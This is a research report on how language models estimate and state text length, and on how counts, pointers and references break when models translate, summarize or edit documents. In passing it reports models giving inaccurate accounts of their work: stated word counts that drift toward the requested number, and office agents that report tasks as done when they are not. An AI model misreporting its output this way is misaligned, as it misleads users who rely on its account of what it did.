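Each answer received a score out of 100 for how close its length came to the target, with a heavier penalty for being too short. When models were told to write a length "equal to" the target, an answer 10% too long scores 82 and one 10% too short scores 61. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 75.4, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0. The other 23 models averaged less than 60. Most did much worse on the longest texts.

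| Model, "equal to" | 16 words | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 58.0 | 79.1 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 67.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Scores like these are too generous for judging self-descriptions. A 198-word abstract scores 95 against a target of 200, but if it states that it has 200 words, the statement is false. Other research on length has the same drawback. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to control length, reports the average gap between requested and actual word counts on a test with targets mostly under 500 words. An average gap of five words would be a good result for length control, but if each text stated its requested word count, nearly all of those statements could still be false.

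"At most" limits were far easier to meet, and 19 of the 26 models averaged above 90 on them. A model's text is therefore much more likely to fit the description "under 200 words" than "200 words", which is another reason for writers to prefer the looser statement.

A second experiment comes closer to self-description. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to write a text of a given length, from 128 to 8,192 words, and then to state how many words it had written. The prompt told the model to give the actual number, not the one requested. Because the count came at the end, when the model had the whole text to work from, the task tested measurement with little of the circularity of the e sentence.

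Most models wrote too much when the target was short and too little when it was long, and the word counts they stated were closer to the target than the actual counts were. A model that stops at 2,000 words when the user wanted 4,000 would therefore probably report more than 2,000. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small Chinese model, gave counts that matched the request even when its text did not. o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more accurate counts, although Gemini's were consistently too low.

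Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models are "deceiving" themselves. A simpler explanation is that a model without a good count gives the most plausible number, which here is the one in the prompt. People often write "Word count: 500" under a 500-word assignment, so the requested number is usually a good guess in ordinary text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the drift toward the requested number matters for translation, because a letter that says it has 300 words also supplies a plausible number.

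The models that reported their length more accurately also tended to follow length instructions better. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found a similar connection in three small open models. All three estimated their own length less accurately as their texts grew. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, estimated its word count much more accurately than its token count, and also kept to word limits better than token limits. These are correlations, so they don't prove that teaching a model to estimate length would make it better at controlling length.

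### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Although models count words poorly, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an internal measure of length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, first published the study in October 2025. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and scanned court rulings. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, which doesn't show where the edge of the page is.

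In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the period after it, but only eight remain. The model correctly predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model continues on the same line.

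The model first estimates how many characters the current line has. It does this with some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These heads in effect count the tokens since the last line break and multiply by four, roughly the average number of characters in a token. They then adjust the result for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

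The model stores this estimate in overlapping patterns of activity. One pattern is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters and another when it has about 45 to 65. If both are active, the count is probably between 45 and 55. Ten such patterns cover lines of up to 150 characters, and their ranges get wider as the count rises. The researchers describe the estimate as a point that moves along a curve (the "manifold" of the title) as the line gets longer.

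Other attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several together can. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, the model predicts a line break.

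Finding a count inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by altering the count. Erasing the part of the model's activity that holds the count made its predictions of line breaks much worse but had little effect on its other predictions. In the aluminum example, they replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Altering the estimate of remaining room had similar results, so the model does use both estimates.

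The researchers also misled the model by adding certain characters. In files that record changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place from which it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line, some attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model became much less likely to predict a break. Of the 180 two-character sequences they tried, most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly ones common in code, badly disrupted that prediction. Adding "@@" also made the model answer incorrectly when asked directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

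The study shows that a model that works with tokens can still track characters, at least approximately. But it doesn't show that Haiku can count the words in a letter, because the lines in the study had at most 150 characters, or about 25 English words, and the count starts again at every line break. A word count has to continue to the end of the text. The estimate is also inexact. Simple classifiers trained to read the count from the model's early layers were typically off by five characters. That is often accurate enough to decide whether a long word fits, but it would usually make "This line has 42 characters" false. A model that uses a number internally may also be unable to state it when asked.

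Haiku is only one model, and now an old one. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models that anyone can download, found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Where newer models lose count

The best recent evidence on counting comes from a much simpler task. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested more than a hundred model variants by asking how many items were in lists such as "a, a, a, a, a", using longer and longer lists until the model could no longer count them reliably. Every model had a limit, usually far below the amount of text it can accept, though newer models often had higher limits.

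The models' accuracy dropped suddenly rather than gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exact answers up to its limit, then jumped to numbers like 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. Round numbers were also common among other models' wrong answers. This should make readers suspicious of a round word count from a model, since a wrong one looks just like a person's honest approximation.

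For several models, the limit changed when Dai and Fan changed the repeated letter or the punctuation between the letters. They conclude that a model counts by moving through a limited series of internal states, like a child counting on her fingers, and starts guessing when it runs out of states. They found support for this in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that made its first mistake at 27 items. Its internal activity closely tracked the true count until about the point where its answers went wrong.

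A later version of the study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), defines the limit as the length at which a model no longer gives the exact answer more than half the time. The estimate is stable, moving by a median of two items when only every fifth trial was used. But by this definition, a model can still miscount fairly often below its limit, so a stated count isn't reliable just because the length is below the limit.

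Reasoning models often used several times as many tokens as their ordinary versions, with little improvement and sometimes a lower limit, so extra reasoning doesn't guarantee a careful count. Dai and Fan also conclude that the models cannot reliably follow even simple rules, which is more than the experiment shows. A long row of identical letters has no landmarks, and a person counting it without marking her place might also lose track. Ordinary prose has different words, sentences and paragraphs, which could make counting easier or harder, so the study applies to word counts only by analogy.

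In one of its experiments, GPT-5.4 mini had to count markers while also answering various kinds of questions. The model's counting suffered most when the questions involved reasoning or code. These questions interfered more than an equal length of irrelevant code in the prompt did, and keeping a second count also interfered less. Translating a letter is also demanding, so an assistant will probably do better to count the words after finishing the translation than to keep a running total as it translates.

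### Drafting, numbering and code

A model can write the count down instead of relying on its internal count. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tells the model to write a countdown, with one word after each number. A five-word sentence would read "5 The 4 cat 3 sat 2 down 1 quietly 0". At each step the model only has to subtract one from the last number, and it stops when it reaches zero. A person or program then has to remove the numbers.

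*Plan-and-Write* (2025) has the model count words as it drafts, then format the final text and make it fluent in a second phase. Like any other edit, rewording a sentence in the second phase can make the first count wrong, so the model should count again at the end.

Less frequent markers can also work. Zhang and colleagues asked models to insert a marker after every 100 words. In shorter and medium-length texts, most models kept the gaps close to 100 words. In longer texts, some became inaccurate, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left gaps of 50 to 800 words. The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini stayed accurate at every length.

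Reasoning models sometimes count like this without being told to. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft an answer in its working notes, count the words and revise the draft if the length was wrong. They report that this helped only partly when the target was 16 words and failed on long texts. Numbering every word of an 8,000-word story would take at least as much writing as the story itself.

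Developers can ask for explicit counting in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, instructed the model to number each word, letter or character before answering whenever someone asked it to count them. Such an instruction improves counting, but it applies only when someone asks for a count. If a user writes "Translate my letter", the model still has to detect that the letter contains a number it should check.

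For long texts, it is safer to have the model count words by running a short program. The program won't skip or repeat words, but its count depends on its rule for what counts as a word. The rule Zhang and colleagues used for English splits words at hyphens, so "well-known" counts as two words, though many readers would count it as one. An assistant that states a word count for a job application or school essay should use the rule the employer or teacher is likely to use.

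A program can also solve the e sentence by trying each number word in the blank, counting the e's in the finished sentence and keeping the word that matches. An automatic repair loop can work the same way. The program has to count the finished text, including the statement of its length. If the French letter has 340 words without that statement, "Cette lettre compte 345 mots" is correct because the sentence itself adds five words.

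## What happens when machines translate statements about form

A limited search of research papers found no study that measures how often self-descriptions stay true when a machine translates them, so this report can't give an error rate for, say, translated word counts. Thrush and colleagues asked models to judge self-describing sentences, not to translate them. The best indirect evidence comes from translations of IFEval, a test whose prompts contain many statements about letters, capitals and length.

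IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, has 541 English prompts. Each asks a model to write something and adds at least one demand that a program, called a verifier, can check by computing a property of the text, such as its word count. A prompt may ask for an answer in capital letters, with a certain number of words, or with a given keyword several times. To test models in other languages, researchers have to carry these demands over, and several teams have described what went wrong.

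### Why demands about form break

Suppose an English prompt asks for an essay that uses the letter c at least 60 times. Finnish uses c almost only in names and foreign words, so even an accurate Finnish translation of the prompt asks for something much harder. An ordinary Hindi essay, written in Devanagari, contains no c at all. Similarly, "Forty words" became false on the French garden notice because translation changed the word count.

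Like the word limit on an application form, these demands concern text still to be written, so translation can't make them false. But it can make them impossible to meet, much harder than in the original, or so easy that they test nothing. Whoever answers the prompt also has much more freedom to choose words that suit the demand than the translator of a finished letter does.

When an IFEval prompt requires a particular word, that word also appears in the verifier's settings. If the prompt asks for one Hindi word for "sneaker" and the verifier checks for another, a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

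### A Hindi prompt that misdescribes itself

Some IFEval prompts also describe their own wording. In one, the model must finish with the phrase "Is there anything else I can help with?" and write nothing after the word "with". This wording implies that "with" is the last word of the quoted phrase, which is true in English.

*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes a Hindi machine translation of this prompt. The phrase becomes "क्या मैं आपकी और कोई मदद कर सकता हूँ?", which ends in "हूँ", but the prompt forbids any words after "साथ", a Hindi word for "with" that isn't in the phrase. The phrase and the word are each translated reasonably, but they no longer match. Replacing "साथ" with "हूँ" would have fixed the prompt. Sarvam-Translate, a 2025 model for Indian languages, probably produced this version, since it was the team's usual translation system.

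Jayakumar and colleagues classify the error as "translationese", or stiff word-for-word translation. However, a more fluent sentence that still mentioned "साथ" would be just as wrong. They dropped fewer than five such prompts, including this one, because repairing them would have complicated the procedure. The same Hindi prompt also contains at least eight requests for "the word" for skyscraper, although the term it gives, "गगनचुंबी इमारत", is two words.

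Other errors changed what a demand required. One prompt asks for a haiku with the keywords "mom" and "mother". Both became "माँ", so the Hindi prompt lists the same keyword twice. Another asks for a Chinese sentence to be translated into German without the word "heute" ("today"). The system translated both the Chinese sentence and "heute" into Hindi, so the new prompt asks for German text that avoids a Hindi word, a requirement that almost any German text meets.

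Self-reference did not always cause trouble. The haiku prompt includes an instruction to repeat the request first, and adds that the request to be repeated "does not include this sentence". This remains true in the Hindi version because "this sentence" now refers to the matching Hindi sentence.

Jayakumar and colleagues report that words like "summarize" in a prompt could make the system perform the task instead of translating the prompt. One prompt asks for a summary of fewer than four sentences in XML, a structured file format. Its Hindi version leaves out the instructions and starts with the passage about quantum entanglement.

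Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* when they translated whole conversations into Russian for a different test. Models sometimes followed instructions inside the conversation, which led to missing text and references to the wrong thing. The team switched to translating one turn at a time, with the earlier turns as context. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked most of the translations against the English, with up to five rounds of revision, and people reviewed the results. People translated all the conversations about editing successive versions of a document.

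This second test also gives a rough idea of how many statements about an answer depend on its wording. Most of its 273 scoring criteria concern meaning, so the team could leave them in English and apply them to Russian answers. The team had to adapt 44, about 16%, because they required or forbade particular words. None of the 44 came from the part of the test that checks whether a model remembers facts from earlier in the conversation.

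### What the adapters changed

Instructions to use capital letters make no sense in Japanese, Arabic or Hindi, whose scripts have no capitals. In *M-IFEval*, Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) dropped these instructions for Japanese but kept them for French and Spanish. They also dropped word-count instructions for Japanese. The reason they give, that Japanese has no letter case, doesn't explain this, but disagreement about where Japanese words begin and end would be reason enough.

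Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, translated IFEval into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results. To keep the versions comparable, they removed a prompt from every language if some scripts could not support it, as with prompts about capital letters. That left 371 of the 541 prompts, so the French and Spanish versions lost instructions that would have worked in those languages.

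Jayakumar and colleagues kept the demand for capitals by adding "Respond in English." to the start of those prompts. Models normally answer in the language of the question, so the instruction is unnecessary in English but has to be stated in Hindi, much as a translator writes "the English original" where the author wrote "this letter". The solution is logical, but it makes the task harder. Scores on these demands were 28 percentage points lower with Hindi prompts than with English ones, compared with 11 to 16 points for other kinds of demand. Some models answered in the language of the prompt, and others answered in English but ignored the demand for capitals.

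The Russian version of IFEval by Tsymboi and colleagues uses re-aiming for letters. Human translators replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic counterparts in requirements about how often a character occurs. Keeping the Latin letters would have been particularly confusing for c, because the Cyrillic letter с looks identical but stands for the sound s and has a different character code. A verifier searching for the Latin letter would find none in a Russian answer full of Cyrillic с's.

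Replacing a letter keeps the demand meaningful but can change its difficulty. Dussolle and colleagues wrote new demands for features of each language, such as using "ñ" exactly five times in Spanish. Across eight models, the average score was 0% on demands about the number of ñ's and 14.3% on demands to avoid katakana, the Japanese script used mostly for foreign words. The researchers contrast these failures with high English scores on tasks like using "c" at least 60 times, but the comparison is uneven because reaching a minimum is easier than hitting an exact number.

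Keywords needed the most elaborate treatment. Jayakumar and colleagues first translated each keyword by itself and put it into the English prompt. They then translated the whole prompt, used pattern matching to check that the translated keyword was still there, and inserted it by hand if it wasn't. This keeps the prompt and the verifier in agreement, but a keyword translated without context can be wrong. For example, "cook" was translated as the noun for a chef when the prompt meant the activity, so the team changed the English to "cooking".

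Native speakers then reviewed 200 keyword items in each of 14 languages. They corrected 5 in Malayalam and Urdu, 9 in Hindi, 58 in Nepali and 61 in Sanskrit. Across all the languages, they corrected 368 of the 2,800 items, or about 13%, even after a procedure designed to protect these words. Only one person checked each language, so some of the variation may come from how strict each reviewer was.

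Pattern matching also handles Russian case endings badly. The word for "book" is "книга", but it becomes "книгу" as the object of a verb. A verifier that accepts only the listed form, "книга", will reject a natural sentence that uses "книгу". Tsymboi and colleagues found IFEval fairly easy to adapt because most of its requirements don't depend on grammar, but they warn that one English-style rule can have many valid Russian forms.

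The Finnish version by Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, involved much less adaptation. They translated the prompts with DeepL, a commercial translation service, and removed 31 that asked for an answer in another language, because their model, Poro 34B, handled only English and Finnish. They describe no changes to letters, keywords or word counts in the remaining 510 prompts.

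Finnish has capital letters, so demands about them still work. Word counts are less comparable, because Finnish often uses one word where English uses several. For example, "talossani" means "in my house". An answer of at least 300 words therefore usually needs more content in Finnish. The best version of the model met 44.7% of the demands in English and 37.8% in Finnish. Some of that gap may come from demands that became harder in translation, but the scores don't measure this separately from any weakness in the model's Finnish.

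### Literal and localized versions compared

Comparing separate tests may greatly overstate the damage done by literal translation, because the models and prompts also differ. On the translated prompts of Ojewale and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B had a gap of 31 points between its best and worst results in English, French and Spanish. Dussolle and colleagues had native speakers prepare the French and Spanish prompts, and the larger Qwen 2.5 32B scored 86.0% in English, 82.5% in Spanish and 81.7% in French.

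Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Marco-Bench-MIF*. For five languages, they prepared a machine-translated version of IFEval and a localized one with adapted demands and cultural references, then tested 25 models on both. The table gives the average percentage of prompts on which a model met every demand.

| Language | Localized | Machine-translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
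| Arabic | 51.29 | 48.77 | +2.52 |
| Yoruba | 22.13 | 19.77 | +2.36 |
| Chinese | 55.24 | 53.60 | +1.64 |
| Malay | 56.31 | 57.36 | −1.05 |
| Spanish | 63.27 | 64.58 | −1.31 |

The differences are small, and in Malay and Spanish, scores were higher on the machine-translated version. They don't match the claim in the paper's abstract that machine-translated data underestimates accuracy by 7–22%. Some individual results differ more, but not always in the same direction. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 7.1 points better on the localized version, while GPT-4o did 5.1 points worse.

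In Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B met 68% of individual demands in the localized version and 58% in the machine-translated version, but it met every demand in a prompt more often in the machine-translated version. These conflicting results are a poor basis for any firm figure.

Jayakumar and colleagues repeat the 7–22% figure and attribute it largely to demands that suit only English, such as capital letters. The comparison can't establish that cause, because localization also changed the subject matter (a story about Thanksgiving could become one about Diwali). Averaging over all the prompts also mixes demands that translation can easily break with many that it can't, such as a request for three bullet points. So the small differences don't show that statements about letters or word counts survive literal translation.

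### Translation under explicit constraints

The versions of IFEval mostly test how models answer a translated prompt. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests translation itself by giving a model a text to translate and one or more rules to follow. It has 4,506 tasks with one rule and 2,838 with several, in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish.

Five types of constraint are pass-or-fail: using the terms in a glossary, preserving the structure of a data file or web page, keeping separators and placeholders, leaving code untranslated, and retaining the tags around protected passages. Programs check these. When a glossary term seems to be missing, a language model checks whether it appears in an inflected form. Another language model scores the translation from 0 to 5 on how well it matches a requested style, and on how well it uses background information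 to resolve ambiguities.

Failing any pass-or-fail constraint reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Otherwise the score is the average of the marks for style and background, if the task has them. A translation with 4 out of 5 for style and 3 out of 5 for background scores 0.7 if all its glossary terms are right, and zero if any of them is wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested 15 models and separately estimated translation quality with xCOMET-XXL, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation. The researchers work at Tencent, which makes the Hy-MT2 translation models.

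| Model | One constraint (%) | Several constraints (%) | Translation quality, one constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.95 | 84.53 | 83.31 |
| Hy-MT2 A3B | 91.94 | 75.80 | 85.55 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.48 | 78.81 | 82.64 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.58 | 57.23 | 80.16 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 40.92 | 7.46 | 70.21 |

The two smallest Qwen models in the table differ by 10 points in translation quality but by 32 in success with single constraints. A translation can thus get a respectable quality score without doing what the user asked for. Most models handled separators and untranslated code almost perfectly. Glossaries were harder, and preserving file structure became much harder when the task had other constraints too.

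The results also show that IFEval is a limited guide to translation. Across all 15 models, the IFEval and IFMTBench rankings had a correlation of 0.92, mostly because large models beat small ones on both. Among the top eight, the correlation was only about 0.65, though eight models are too few to estimate it well.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover length limits or forbidden words. It also has no constraint type that requires the source text's statements about itself to stay true, so a model could translate "This page is in English" as "Cette page est en anglais" and still get full marks for following instructions. The quality score might even be higher with the error. If the reference translation keeps "300 words" and a model correctly updates the number to 345, a program that compares the two could count the correction as a mistake.

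## What happens when models summarize, excerpt and edit

Summaries, excerpts and edits mostly endanger counts, text pointers and numbered references, which depend on other parts of the text. Suppose a shop's returns policy contains these sentences, several pages apart:

- Section 2: "You may return goods within 30 days."
- Section 3: "We refund postage in the four cases below."
- Section 5: "Customers in countries with a star in this table pay no fee."
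- Section 7: "The 30-day limit in section 2 does not apply to gifts."

A model that summarizes the policy may keep the sentence about four cases but list only the two most common. Changing "four" to "two" would make the sentence match the list, but it would also tell customers that the shop refunds postage in fewer cases than it does, because the number describes the shop's rules as well as the list. "We refund postage in four cases, including damaged goods and late delivery" describes both accurately.

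If someone pastes the sentence from section 5 into an email without the table, "this table" no longer refers to anything. Retrieval systems can cause the same problem. They cut documents into short passages, search for the ones relevant to a question and give those to a model. The sentence about stars can end up in one passage and the table in another. If a model receives the sentence next to a table from another document, it may read the stars from the wrong table.

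An edit to one sentence can make another sentence false. If the shop shortens the limit in section 2 to 14 days, section 7 still mentions a 30-day limit. Each sentence looks fine by itself, and a model given only section 2 can't find the problem.

### Damage over a long chain of edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a user repeatedly hands it to a model. It tests 19 models with DELEGATE-52, which uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

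Every editing task in the test is paired with one that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer for every task. Ten such round trips make a chain of 20 edits.

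To compare the final document with the original, the researchers wrote a program for each domain that breaks a document into its parts. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead doesn't lower it.

| Model | Score after 2 edits (%) | After 10 edits (%) | After 20 edits (%) |
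|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the three best models lost about 25% and all 19 models lost about half. Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models kept it essentially intact. Losses were greater in longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000.

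Most of the damage happened suddenly, although the averages make it look gradual. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each lost at least ten points. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains and 55% of GPT-5.4's included at least one such drop. A few perfect early edits are therefore little reason to trust later ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors.

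When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by an average of six points. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much input, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The models often wrote out whole files instead of making small changes with code, although GPT-5.4 used code much more than GPT-4.1.

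This result applies only to a simple set of tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work and using tools built for a particular domain.

DELEGATE-52 doesn't score self-descriptions separately, and its method could miss many that become false. The program that scores recipes ignores the order of the ingredients. If a recipe has a step to mix "the first three ingredients" and a model shuffles the list, the step becomes wrong but the score stays the same.

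The round trip can hide errors too. Suppose the ledger opens with "This file lists 120 payments". If a model splits the ledger into smaller files and copies this line into one of them, the line is false there. When the model merges the files, the line becomes true again, and the model gets a perfect score. The round trip also can't test summaries, because nobody can restore a document from its summary.

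### What newer models can do

Companies have since replaced the best models in DELEGATE-52, and scores for the study's GPT models had already risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. Results for newer models come from other tests, which mostly involve office files.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 210 tasks with spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and Word files. Programs checked whether the model had made the requested change and left the rest of the file intact. The best result was 67%, from GPT-5.5. The same model scored 14% with a fixed set of document commands, but between 52% and 67% when it could write and run its own code. One common failure was making each local edit correctly but losing track of the whole document.

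*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models and three people on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 87% of the tasks, and the people averaged 83%. When a task combined several edits, Opus 5 completed 84% and the people 69%. Other models did much worse than Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 completed 67% overall.

The newest results are higher still. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the top models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They lose the remaining points mostly by misreading the screen, and usually still report the work as done.

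Today's best models are much better at editing than the DELEGATE-52 scores suggest. But none of these tests repeats the chain of 20 edits, so they can't show how much damage still builds up. A model's report that it finished the job is also still poor evidence that the document is correct.

### Mapping what depends on what

A model can fix section 7 of the returns policy only if something draws its attention there. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, do this by mapping the connections between a document's parts before anyone edits it. The map has four kinds of link:

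- A reference link joins a passage to something it names, such as "Figure 3".
- A dependency link joins a passage to an earlier one it needs in order to make sense. To find these, a language model considers whether the later passage would become incomplete or ambiguous if the earlier one disappeared.
- A containment link joins a section to its paragraphs, tables and figures.
- A similarity link joins passages on related topics.

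When a user requests an edit, the software finds the passage to change and follows its links in both directions. It gives the model the passages it finds, starting with those that have reference links, until it reaches a size limit. After the edit, it checks the references and terminology and updates the map.

Wang and colleagues work through a user's edit to a 10,000-token paper on hotel pricing. Theorem 2, in section 3, bounds the gap between a pricing method's revenue and the best possible revenue. The original bound, O(log n), allows the gap to grow slowly with the number of booking periods. The user wants to change the bound to O(1), which would keep the gap below a fixed limit however many periods there are.

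The map shows that sections 4, 5 and 6 cite Theorem 2 by number. Section 4 also calls it "the optimality guarantee" and section 5 calls it "our main theorem", names that a search for "Theorem 2" would miss. The software retrieves about 1,200 tokens, or 12% of the paper. The model changes the theorem, two parts of its proof and four paragraphs in later sections. In section 5, for example, "O(log n) bound" becomes "O(1) bound". Without the map, a model given only section 3 would have left the old bound in the later sections.

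The edited paper is consistent but may not be true. The case study in Section 5 supported the old bound. The edited section reports that it supports a stronger one, although nobody has rechecked the data. The map shows an editor which sentences to reconsider, but someone still has to decide what each should say.

The full test had 1,900 cases, all with synthetic documents. In 300 of them, the model had to edit something that other passages relied on:

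| What the edit changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Figure and table captions | 80 |
| Definitions and terms | 70 |
| Code examples | 60 |
| Theorems and equations | 50 |
| Citations and bibliographies | 40 |

Wang and colleagues compared LEDGER with five other ways of choosing what the model sees, and averaged the results over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| What the model received | Consistency (%) | Valid references (%) |
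|---|---|---|
| A fixed stretch of text around the edit | 44.2 | 50.2 |
| Passages on similar topics | 49.8 | 55.6 |
| The whole document | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| Earlier interactions and similar passages | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Similar passages and the sections around them | 63.5 | 68.9 |
| Passages chosen by LEDGER | 76.5 | 76.7 |

Adding the reference links raised consistency from 71% to 76%, the largest single gain. LEDGER's consistency was 86% on edits to items such as captions and definitions, but only 54% when the task was to move, merge or split sections, which is when numbered references are most likely to break.

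Some of the published figures are inconsistent. A case should pass overall only if it meets every criterion, yet LEDGER's pass rate of 78% is higher than its consistency score. The whole-document method supposedly gave models at least 5,000 tokens, but its reported average is 1,822 tokens per edit. The advantage of following links is plausible, but these problems make its exact size doubtful.

LEDGER also has two gaps that matter for self-descriptions. For example, it gives "The four cases below" no reference link because the phrase doesn't name a section or figure. It also doesn't create a dependency link from the phrase to the cases, because it looks for those links only from later passages to earlier ones. Containment or similarity may still connect the sentence to its list, but with lower priority.

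The other gap is in the reference check, which confirms only that a cited section or figure exists. It catches a reference to a deleted section 4 but misses one that now leads to the wrong section 4.

### Making extracted sentences stand alone

When an excerpt breaks a pointer, the main remedy is to rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense on its own. Choi and colleagues' study of such rewriting dealt mostly with pronouns and missing names. Self-descriptions should be rewritten too, but the right repair depends on what the sentence points to.

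| Sentence in the policy | Version that stands alone |
|---|---|
| The 30-day limit in section 2 does not apply to gifts | The shop's 30-day limit on returns does not apply to gifts |
| We refund postage in the four cases below | The shop refunds postage in four cases: damaged goods, late delivery, wrong items and product recalls |
| This policy has seven sections | The shop's returns policy of May 2026 has seven sections |

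The first two versions replace a pointer with what it pointed to. The last is an attributed statement. For a statement like this, that is the only kind of repair that meets Choi and colleagues' standard, which requires the rewritten sentence to be true in the same circumstances as the original. Changing the sentence to describe the excerpt ("This excerpt has one section") would make it true but useless. Including the date helps because the shop may later add a section.

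Sometimes a short rewrite isn't possible. "Customers in countries with a star in this table pay no fee" needs the table or a list of the countries, which could be long. Choi and colleagues' annotators could not fix some sentences with small changes, and sentences that rely on tables and long lists are probably more likely than most to be among them. In such cases, it is better to include the table in the excerpt or leave the sentence out.

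A retrieval system can rewrite its passages in advance or fetch the missing context when someone asks a question. LEDGER's results favor fetching context by following links, because using only passages on similar topics gave poor consistency. Those results are about editing, so they apply to answering questions only by analogy.

When a model rewrites passages in advance, it may misidentify the table that "this table" refers to and insert the wrong countries. The error won't be apparent from the stored passage, so the system should keep a link to the original.

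### Citation numbers in summaries

Suppose a medical review says "A larger trial found no benefit (12)", where 12 refers to an entry in its bibliography. A model that summarizes the review can drop the number, keep it or renumber it.

If the model drops the citation number, the summary doesn't become false, but the reader can no longer tell which trial it refers to. If the model keeps the number without the bibliography, the reader can't look up "12". The reader may also mistake it for the assistant's own twelfth source, because many assistants number the web pages they consult. Combining summaries of two reviews causes a similar problem, since each review has its own reference 12.

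Renumbering works if the summary includes a new list. If the trial is the second source the summary cites, the model has to change its number to 2 in both the text and the list, much as Shimane's officials had to relabel items and the references to them. In a short summary, the safest choice is to replace the number with a name, such as "the 2024 Oslo trial", which stays correct wherever someone pastes it.

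The editing studies offer little evidence on which of these outcomes is most common. LEDGER's 40 citation cases include changing the citation style and adding or removing sources, but Wang and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. The model was also editing a document that still had its bibliography, which a summary usually omits.

### Live references and plain text

In some file formats, references are live links that update when the document changes, like the LaTeX labels that fill in section numbers. Models might break fewer references in these formats than in plain text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *tmu*, come close to testing this, but the two formats they compare, LaTeX and .tmu, both have live links. A .tmu file stores a document as a tree of sections, formulas and references.

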